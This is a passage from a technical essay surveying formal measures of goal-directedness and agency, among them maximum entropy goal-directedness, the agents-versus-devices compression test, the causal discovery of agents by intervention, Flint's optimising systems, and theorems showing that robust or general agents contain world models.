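The two mice swap scores because both calculations subtract the uncertainty of an 80:20 split from 1 bit. The split comes from the floor for empowerment and from the mouse's choices for MEG. Mouse B's MEG score therefore requires a record of the direction it chose. If an analyst could see only where Mouse B ended up and treated that as its decision, Mouse B would score 0.28 bits, the same as Mouse A.

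MEG doesn't measure how much a choice changes the chance of reaching the goal. A mouse that always chooses correctly but slips 49% of the time gets the cheese on only 51% of its attempts, yet it scores a full bit. If it slips 50% of the time, its choice makes no difference and it scores zero. Similarly, if the prisoner pounds on a locked door that cannot give way, she scores zero for the goal of getting out. If pounding has one chance in a million of working and her alternatives have none, it scores as highly as turning a key would.

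### What follows from the definition

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. They adapted their approach from a method by Brian Ziebart for inferring goals from behaviour. If a utility function were plugged into the older method with β fixed at 1, the result would depend on the scale of the utilities. A mouse that never misses would then have an accuracy of −0.13 nats with utilities of +1 and −1 and −0.018 with +2 and −2, so doubling the utilities would make it look more goal-directed. For Mouse A, the same doubling would lower the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82.

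The score is never negative, because a uniform guess is always one of the policies to choose from. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one, and a system reaches it by following the only optimal policy. A mouse that makes ten choices between left and right can therefore score up to 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A longer task can provide more evidence, so a raw score is hard to interpret without the number of decisions and options.

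They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is a uniform guess. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that this makes all mice equally goal-directed towards cheese when they are in a box that has none. The mice do score equally, but their score is zero, which is better read as an absence of evidence than as a sign that they all want cheese. The result is less satisfactory for a mouse that searches hard for cheese that isn't there, because it can score above zero only if the causal model includes some chance of finding cheese.

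A policy that always does the worst possible thing scores as highly as one that always does the best. For example, a mouse that flees from the cheese every time scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it. This is reasonable if the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, but it is odd to call this pursuing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed score that is negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice, so the fleeing mouse scores −1 bit. The signed version suits the study of effective action better because the unsigned score alone doesn't distinguish success from failure.

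When the goal is unknown, the analyst can choose a class of utility functions and take the highest score that any of them gives. In the mouse's box, a utility function over getting the cheese can only rank getting it above missing it, below missing it, or equal to missing it. The search matters more in larger worlds, where many different goals might fit. It also makes the choice of target important, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions can be the goal.

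### Estimating the score from records

If the policy is unknown, one can estimate MEG by averaging over recorded decisions. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, but with few records it is too high, because the analyst picks β after seeing the data. Suppose somebody watches a coin-tossing mouse once. An infinite β perfectly predicts a move towards the cheese, and an infinitely negative β perfectly predicts a move away, so the estimate is 1 bit in either case, although the true score is zero. Over ten trials, the estimate still averages about 0.08 bits. The error disappears as the number of trials grows.

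To know what a goal predicts, the analyst must know what each option would have led to, including options the system never took, so recorded behaviour alone is also not enough. In practice, the analyst must be able to run other policies in the same environment.

### The algorithm

When a system makes many decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this in Markov decision processes, the same kind of model in which Turner and colleagues defined POWER. For a given β, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. There, an action's value is just its expected utility. One step earlier, it is the immediate utility plus a kind of smoothed maximum of the values available at the next step:

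(1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value)

When β is large, this is close to the ordinary maximum, because a highly rational agent will take the best action when it gets there. The values then give the probability of each action by the same formula as for a single decision.

The algorithm finds the right β by comparing the expected utility of the real policy with that of the predicted one. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers it if the real system does worse. Mouse A, for example, has an expected utility of 0.6. If the search starts at β = 0.5, the predicted mouse gets the cheese 73% of the time and has an expected utility of 0.46. The difference is 0.14, so with a step size of 1 the new β is 0.64. The next step brings it to 0.67, and it settles at 0.69. The search can't get stuck at a false peak because accuracy has only one peak as β varies. For a perfect system the best β is infinite,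 so the algorithm only approaches the true score.

When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search may stop at a local maximum and miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. They measured MEG both for this reward and for an unknown utility function over squares, represented by a small neural network.

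In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a fraction ε of its moves, which it made at random:

| ε | MEG for the known reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The first column starts surprisingly low. An agent that follows the best policy nine times out of ten scores only 2.4 for the known reward, compared with 37.8 for a perfect agent in the second experiment.

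A likely reason is that MEG's formula models agents as making mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward. The agent in the experiment makes its random moves anywhere, including beside the cliff, where they lose the most. A modelled agent would have to be far more random overall to lose as much reward, so it predicts the real agent's moves badly. When the goal is unknown, the network can search for a utility function that better fits the real agent's mistakes. A system can therefore pursue the goal and still have a low MEG, if its mistakes don't follow the pattern in the formula.

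In the second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the goal grew from one square to four, which made it easier to reach:

| Goal squares | MEG for the known reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the known reward roughly halves, though it rises a little at the end. A simpler case explains the fall. Suppose a mouse faces four doors and always takes the first. If only that door leads to cheese, the goal of reaching cheese predicts the choice with certainty, and the mouse scores 2 bits. If the first two doors both lead to cheese, the goal predicts only that the mouse will take one of them. The first door then has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a random guess, and the mouse scores 1 bit. If all four doors lead to cheese, the score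 is zero. The mouse behaves the same way each time, but the easier the goal is to reach, the less we can infer from its success about what it was trying to do.

If the goal is unknown, the analyst can suppose that the mouse wants whatever is behind the first door, which scores 2 bits in every case. Similarly, the agent in CliffWorld heads for the nearest goal squares even when others would do as well, so a narrower goal that contains only those squares predicts its path better than its actual reward function does. This keeps the unknown-goal score high. But the best-fitting goal is then not the one the researchers built the agent to pursue, so it would be a mistake to read MEG's best utility function as the system's real one.

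With one goal square, the unknown-goal score (34.3) is lower than the known-goal score (37.8). If the network can represent the real reward function, the true unknown-goal score cannot be lower, so the search probably did not find the best function.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. Dennett's lectern always stays where it is, and anyone can predict this without mentioning desires. But if an analyst listed "stay" and "leave" as the lectern's options, a wish to stay would predict its behaviour one bit better than random guessing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a stronger baseline in *Agents and Devices*. They compute the probability that a system is better described as an *agent*, which optimises some function, than as a *device*, which turns inputs directly into outputs.

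They start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, then update on the system's behaviour with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs given the inputs, averaged over all the agents the analyst considers, and M_device is the same average over devices. These averages automatically penalise needlessly flexible descriptions, because a description that could fit almost anything must spread its probability over many behaviours and so gives little to the one that occurred.

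Orseau and colleagues tested this on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, each being to reach a particular balloon, and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. As a device, it reacts to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations, and about 10¹⁴ ways of assigning one move to each. The experimenters made the triangle follow several paths and computed how many nats each description needed to encode them:

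| Path | As a device | As an agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Near 0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Near 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the path of the wall-following triangle without giving it a goal such as avoiding walls. In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon and turns towards another before reaching it. A model of the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal needs 92.1 nats to describe this path, while a model of it as a device needs 64.5. If the agent model allows occasional changes of goal, it needs only 30.3. Someone who changes goals partway can therefore still count as an agent, provided that they don't do it too often.

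The probability does not measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. On the roundabout route, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away, but the odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the straight route, because the longer path provides more evidence. The method must also divide all the probability between agent and device, even when the triangle is not much of either. On the random path, it gives 92% to the device, although a uniform guess among four moves would describe the 100 steps in 138.6 nats, better than either description. MEG would correctly give the triangle a score close to zero on this path.

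Suppose each mouse makes ten choices, with the cheese on each side five times, and Mouse A chooses correctly four times out of five on both sides. If Mouse A is a device, it needs a separate rule for each side, and the probability of its choices is 1/900. If it is an agent that wants cheese, it has a single error rate for both sides, and the probability is 1/495. The probability that Mouse A is an agent is then 0.65. For Mouse B, which makes no wrong choices, it is 0.77. Both figures depend on the list of devices. If the only device were "go to the side with the cheese", with a single error rate, it would predict the choices exactly as well as the goal, and both mice would stay at 0.5. Orseau and colleagues likewise see the thermostat as a borderline case that the two kinds of description fit about equally well. By contrast, describing AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game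 Go, as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while its goal of winning is easy to state.

Ideally, the list of devices would include every program a computer can run, with shorter programs given more weight. But one such program consists of a planner together with a goal, so calling a system an agent could never shorten its description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Almost everything might then look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for the time its planning takes. To counter this, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. Whether a complex system counts as an agent may therefore depend on the choice of penalties.

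### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They call a policy goal-directed if it is more likely to come from picking a random reward function and optimising it than from picking a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

Suppose a mouse on the firm floor gets one random reward for having the cheese and another for missing it. Half of these reward functions favour going towards the cheese and half favour going away from it. Since there are four deterministic policies, going towards the cheese and going away from it each score 0.5/0.25 = 2, while always going left scores zero.

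Larger worlds have too many reward functions to list, so Xu and Rivera generate policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from a random reward, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They also use *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most states. Sparse rewards are simpler than rewards that differ everywhere, and doing well on them requires looking further ahead.

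In small random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits, as Turner and colleagues' work on POWER would suggest. The method did less well in Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were detecting something else, such as how often the taxi stayed put.

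They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems using the error on every token (a word or part of a word) and others using the error on only one random token. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activity, and it correctly ranked copies trained on a second set of problems. But learning from fewer tokens is only loosely like pursuing a sparse goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting traces of the training process instead, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer their interpretation to this one.

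Rajcic and Søgaard tested a related assumption by training up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its weights, and it did no better than chance. They argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so networks with the same goal share no common feature for a classifier to detect. The result concerns weights rather than internal activity, so it doesn't directly contradict the LLaMA experiment, but it suggests that such classifiers cannot be relied on to find goals in general.

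Later research on language models has moved further from MEG. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds, examining both its behaviour and its internal activity. The model's success varied with the difficulty of the task but not with irrelevant changes to the grid, although objects that looked like goals sometimes misled it. Its internal activity was consistent with having a goal, but altering that activity did not reliably change its behaviour, so a causal link between the two remains unproven. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's performance with what its abilities would allow, instead of with a random guess.

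### Limits of MEG

MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may be impractical in large environments. CliffWorld, by comparison, has only 40 squares. Each adjustment of β requires recalculating the values of all actions, and if the goal is unknown, the calculation must also search over utility functions. Approximations exist, but they give only an approximate lower bound on MEG.

MEG is also harder to apply when agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG can treat the second mouse as part of the surroundings if its behaviour is fixed. If both mice adapt to each other, the analyst has to model what each expects of the other, and the computation grows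 exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MEG also covers only the situations that a system meets. Two policies that differ in a single early move can end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores, even if they would act identically everywhere else. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may also fail in new ones. For example, the gambler plays the red slot machine because she likes red. As long as the red machine pays better, the goal of winning money predicts her choice perfectly, and she scores a full bit. If somebody swaps the odds on half of the days, she still plays red, so she makes the better choice only half the time and scores zero.

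## Finding agents by changing their surroundings

While the odds on the slot machines stayed the same, no record of the gambler's play, however long, could have shown that she was choosing by colour. A fixed routine and flexible pursuit of a goal can look identical when conditions don't change, so an observer has to change them to tell the two apart.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

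One of their examples is a mouse that has to choose left or right before it knows where the cheese is. The floor is icy and takes the mouse where it chose to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change the ice, the usual place of the cheese, or both:

| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
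|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the first row, a mouse that goes right out of habit behaves the same as one that wants cheese. Moving the cheese distinguishes the two. A mouse that goes to whichever side usually has the cheese but ignores the ice passes that test, but it fails when the ice starts reversing most moves. The mouse must also be able to find out about each change, for example over repeated trials. Otherwise it might fail to adapt only because it hasn't noticed the change yet.

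### Mr Jones changes his grass

An ordinary causal graph of Mr Jones's garden has two variables, the sprinkler (on or off) and the lawn (green or brown), with an arrow from the first to the second. The graph is the same for his neighbour, who waters because he likes the sprinkler's hiss. To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues use a *mechanised causal graph*, which adds a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, specifying how it depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the lawn's is how the grass responds to water.

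MacDermott and colleagues imagine replacing the grass with a kind that needs less water. Suppose the old grass has the same chances of staying green as the lawn had in the dry summer, and the new grass has the same chances as in the wet one. Watering is then worthwhile only with the old grass, so Mr Jones stops watering when he gets the new one. Changing the lawn's mechanism changed the sprinkler's mechanism, so the analyst draws an arrow from the lawn's mechanism to the sprinkler's. The neighbour keeps watering after the change, so his graph has no such arrow.

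The new arrow points in the opposite direction to the ordinary one, because the effects of watering now help explain the watering. Mr Jones knows what kind of grass he has before he decides, so no influence travels back in time.

Changing a mechanism differs from changing a single outcome. If somebody paints the lawn green after Mr Jones has set the sprinkler for the day, the colour changes too late to affect that day's decision. A change to a mechanism applies to every repeated trial, so the system has a chance to learn about it. To observe the resulting policy, the experimenter has to watch many trials after the learning has settled.

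### From experiments to decisions and goals

The algorithm first finds the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first, and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. If they do for any setting of the others, there is an arrow from the first to the second. Mr Jones's garden has four variables, including mechanisms, so there are 12 pairs to check. The icy box has six variables and 30 pairs.

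The experimenter then disconnects variables to find out which arrows between mechanisms reveal a goal. The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese's location. But if the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was only a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to disconnect. The mouse's response to the cheese's location therefore shows that it values the cheese for its own sake.

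A second check removes the effect of the mouse's choice on where it ends up. If the ice sends the mouse left or right at random, whatever it chose, a mouse that wants cheese stops adapting its choice to where the cheese usually is. If it kept adapting, it would not be doing so for the sake of the consequences.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks *terminal*. Such an arrow runs from the mechanism of a *utility variable*, which the agent cares about, to the mechanism of a *decision variable*, which the agent controls. In the garden, Mr Jones adapts to the new grass, the lawn affects nothing else in the model, and he would not adapt if the sprinkler were disconnected from the lawn. The algorithm therefore labels the sprinkler a decision and the lawn a utility. It assigns each group of decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows to a single agent.

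Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets the whole graph right under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents respond optimally to every change that the experimenter makes.
- An agent that finds several policies equally good always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
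- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Few real systems satisfy the second assumption, and few experimenters could satisfy the fifth. The fourth rules out in advance anything that passes the checks without being a decision, so it presupposes much of what the experiment is supposed to show. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds a decision if the model includes something the agent wants, or a means to it, and the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. However, under these weaker conditions the algorithm may also find decisions where there are none.

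The first assumption fails when a person and a robot work towards the same goal, and the algorithm identifies them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that influences its own goal only through someone else's response. For example, a manager's bonus payments may directly affect only a worker's income, but her policy for awarding them affects how hard the worker works, and so how well her department does.

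### What goes wrong with badly chosen variables

Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn only because he wants to sell his house. If the model includes the sale price, cutting the link between lawn and price stops him from caring about the grass, and the algorithm labels the price as the utility. If the analyst leaves the price out, the algorithm labels the lawn as the utility. It cannot detect a goal that is missing from the model, so it labels the nearest cause of that goal.

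Decisions can shift in the same way. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer may or may not give correct readings. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it omits correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility and the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing it. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable and conclude that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables.

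The boundary of the system matters too. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of many programs trained by *reinforcement learning* (learning from rewards). The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its policy is fixed after training. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is plausible, but it means that whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether its designers are counted as part of the system.

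Mechanism variables can reveal influence that an ordinary graph does not show. Earlier researchers had proposed making a content recommender safer by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. The graph suggested that the recommender would then have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues note that if the user model was built from past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions shift after they see recommendations. A change in how easily opinions shift would then change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to its own effect on people, which is the sign of a goal-directed influence.

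This test needs less behaviour but more intervention than the method of Orseau and colleagues, which checks whether a goal shortens the description of behaviour. Kenton and colleagues note that a single choice between two options is too short to compress, but a system can still adapt it. They add that compression uses only what a system does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. However, an observer can apply compression to a recording, while this test requires running the system again with different grass.

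### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint also relies on disturbances, but does not separate an agent from its environment. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller set of target states, and still does so if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that optimises and the thing being optimised.

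His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. If each adjustment is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and so on towards 1.414. Resetting x to 2 while the program is running barely delays it, because the next value is 1.2 again. But the program reaches 1.414 only from some values of x, which form its basin of attraction. Resetting x to −1 sends the program to −1.414, whose square is also two, and resetting it to 10 makes the values grow without limit.

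Flint compares such systems by their robustness and their retargetability. Robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Retargetability is whether a very small change to the system would make it move just as reliably towards a different target. (For Turner and Tadepalli, a decision procedure was retargetable if rearranging its settings changed the outcome it favoured, which is a similar idea.)

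A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, and rolls back if pushed. It therefore counts as an optimising system, but not a retargetable one, because no small change to the ball will make it come to rest halfway up the slope. That would require reshaping the valley.

A room with a heater and a thermostat also returns to its target after a disturbance, such as an open window. Unlike the ball, it is easy to retarget by turning the dial. One commenter on Flint's post noted that tampering with the temperature sensor also retargets it. If the sensor reads three degrees too low, a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 23.

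The thermostat passes Flint's test because opening a window changes the temperature but not the effect of the heater. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test because rewiring the heater makes it cool the room when switched on. The thermostat then makes a cold room colder and never switches the heater off.

The third case comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. A cap keeps water in a bottle. Suppose that without the cap, the water would survive a bumpy journey with probability 1/1024. By Yudkowsky's measure, the cap has 10 bits of optimisation power, although it seems absurd to say that it optimises anything. Flint's definition excludes the cap because it does nothing to get water from the floor into the bottle, so there is no large basin from which the system moves to the target.

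| | Returns to its target after a disturbance | A small change gives it a new target | Adapts if its actions have new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capped bottle of water | No | No | No |
| Mr Jones and his lawn | Yes | Yes, if his tastes change | Yes |

These answers depend on which states the analyst considers. Water in a capped bottle settles at the bottom after somebody shakes it, so if "settled" is the target, the bottle is an optimising system like the ball. A commenter raised a more general form of this problem. An analyst can add variables to the description of a system and stipulate that they always reset to zero. This makes the set of starting states as large as the analyst likes without enlarging the target, so almost any system can look like a powerful optimiser.

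Other commenters found cases that the definition seems to get wrong. It seems to include a metal bar that is hot at one end, because the bar's temperature evens out from nearly any starting state. It seems to exclude a program that finds a minimum by solving an equation in one step, because the program never moves through intermediate states. It also seems to exclude an agent that only wants to leave a chess set undisturbed, because the agent's target is as large as its basin. *Defining optimization* accepts that systems like the metal bar are optimisers and treats agents as a more interesting subclass.

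Robustness is also hard to reduce to one number. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider gun repeatedly sends small moving shapes across the grid. An experimenter could flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps, and count the shapes. Some flips might do nothing, and others might destroy the gun. According to the draft, a single measure probably wouldn't capture all these effects.

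Flint's definition does not identify which part of an optimising system is the agent, as Kenton and colleagues point out. This is its main limitation for the study of agency. Retargetability does not obviously help, since changing almost any part of a system changes where it is likely to end up. Filan would look inside the system instead. In a later review of his post, he describes agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. For example, a bottle cap and a very clever device for keeping bottles shut could ordinarily behave alike, but an engineer who looked inside them would see the difference without having to attack either.

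### The dimensions of agency

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm gives yes-or-no answers. In their post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues use the same causal graphs to describe several ways in which agency varies by degree:

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | The range of options | A thermostat controls only a heater, while a person can move and speak in many ways |
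| Influence | How much the choice changes outcomes | A language model affects more if millions of people use it than if only its developers do |
| Adaptation | How behaviour responds to changed consequences | Mr Jones stops watering grass that doesn't need it |
| Coherence | How similar the goals behind different decisions are | A government can pursue a building project for decades, while early language-model agents such as AutoGPT soon strayed from their tasks |
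| Self-preservation | How far the system acts to keep itself going | People do this, while a satellite navigation system does not |

Adaptation has four parts. *Speed* is how long the system takes to respond to a change. *Effectiveness* is how well the system does after the change, compared with before. For example, when the ice starts reversing most moves, a mouse that adapts fully still gets the cheese 70% of the time, while one that keeps going right drops to 30%. *Robustness* here means the range of changes in its surroundings that the system can handle, and *retargetability* is the range of goals it can take on.

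The result depends on how long a system has to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a classification from Dennett, who distinguishes creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, but a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur, so an experimenter who watches for a day will see only the person adapt.

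A system can have more of one dimension of agency than another system and less of a second. MacDermott and colleagues judge the Go-playing program AlphaGo to be more coherent than any human but to have far fewer degrees of freedom. They also mention how clearly a system is separated from its environment and how much it can perceive, and they leave open whether a smaller set of independent dimensions underlies the list. Until someone finds a common scale, a ranking of systems by overall agency depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

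### What adaptation requires an agent to know

All these tests treat the system as a black box, but a system that adapts well to many changes must have information about how its surroundings work. Two theorems make this precise. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally linked variables. The experimenter changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to choose well without further practice. If it can do this for a large enough set of changes, its policy contains a causal model of the environment.

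A simplified example shows how someone could extract the model. A man decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. He wants to have it exactly when it rains, and he values both kinds of mistake equally, so he takes it if the chance of rain is above 1/2. Suppose an experimenter can make it rain. She tells him that she will do so with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone, then raises m until he starts taking the umbrella. If he switches at m = 3/8, the natural chance of rain r must satisfy

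3/8 + (5/8) × r = 1/2

so r is 0.2. The experimenter has learned the chance of rain without ever watching the weather.

She can find causes in the same way. If she first forces the air pressure down and he now switches at m = 1/6, his policy implies a 40% chance of rain at low pressure. If she instead turns the needle of a barometer to "storm" and his switching point stays at 3/8, his policy correctly implies that the needle has no effect on rain. From records of needle positions and rainfall alone, she would see a strong correlation but could not tell which causes which.

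Richens and Everitt prove that optimal policies for all such changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the agent's utility. If the agent is allowed some *regret*, a shortfall from the best possible result of up to a fixed amount, the extracted model is only approximate. For instance, if the man gets 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a mistake, a regret of 0.1 lets him switch at any m between 0.31 and 0.44, so the experimenter could estimate the chance of rain as anywhere from 11% to 27%. With small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the experimenter may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out good policies.

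The theorem requires that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility, so it covers a forecaster or a man with an umbrella, but not Mr Jones, whose watering changes the lawn. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also requires the best policy to depend on the environment, and the agent to cope with changes to every environment variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

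### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Here the agent's actions do change the environment. A *world model*, in their sense, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. (The term is loose elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.)

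The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and alert her. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must succeed at every goal up to this depth with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If the true probability of moving to some state after some action is P, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

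√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

On Mouse B's slippery floor, where a move goes the right way with probability 0.8, the limits on the error are:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19 percentage points | 57 percentage points |
| 101 | 6 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

If an agent comes nearly as close to the best possible performance on very long tasks as on short ones, it must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

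The proof extracts the model by offering the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, the experimenter asks Mouse B to make 100 moves and lets it choose between two goals, slipping at most k times or slipping more than k times. A competent mouse picks the first goal when k is 20 or more and the second when k is 19 or less. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the mouse slips about 20% of the time, even if the mouse can't report the figure.

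Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not have a world model. For example, a mouse that steps left to reach cheese shows that stepping left is more likely to work than stepping right, but not how much more likely. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 51% and 49% or 100% and zero.

The experiment used agents trained on random experience in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. A simplified extraction method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly with the square root of the goal depth the agent could handle. The results suggest the strict conditions matter less in practice, at least in small worlds the agent can see in full.

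### What the theorems leave open

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in an old one. If two variables always change together within a single step, a complete table of next-state probabilities does not show which causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which is the cause, but it may make mistakes once somebody interferes with one of the variables.

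Neither theorem shows how an agent stores its model or whether it plans with it. Richens and colleagues state that their result shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, although nothing in it would resemble a map or a simulation. The model can also miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, the model's estimate for an agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% can be off by nearly 0.5 percentage points, about five times the probability itself.

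People often cite the result without its conditions. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) says the result establishes that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The proof covers only finite worlds with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other and the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove some of these restrictions.

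Effective action implies a world model only if it is also general, because a system can achieve one goal in familiar surroundings without such a model. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at the right temperature with no model of the weather, the walls or the heater. It can do this because it has one simple goal and its designers chose a rule that works in ordinary rooms.

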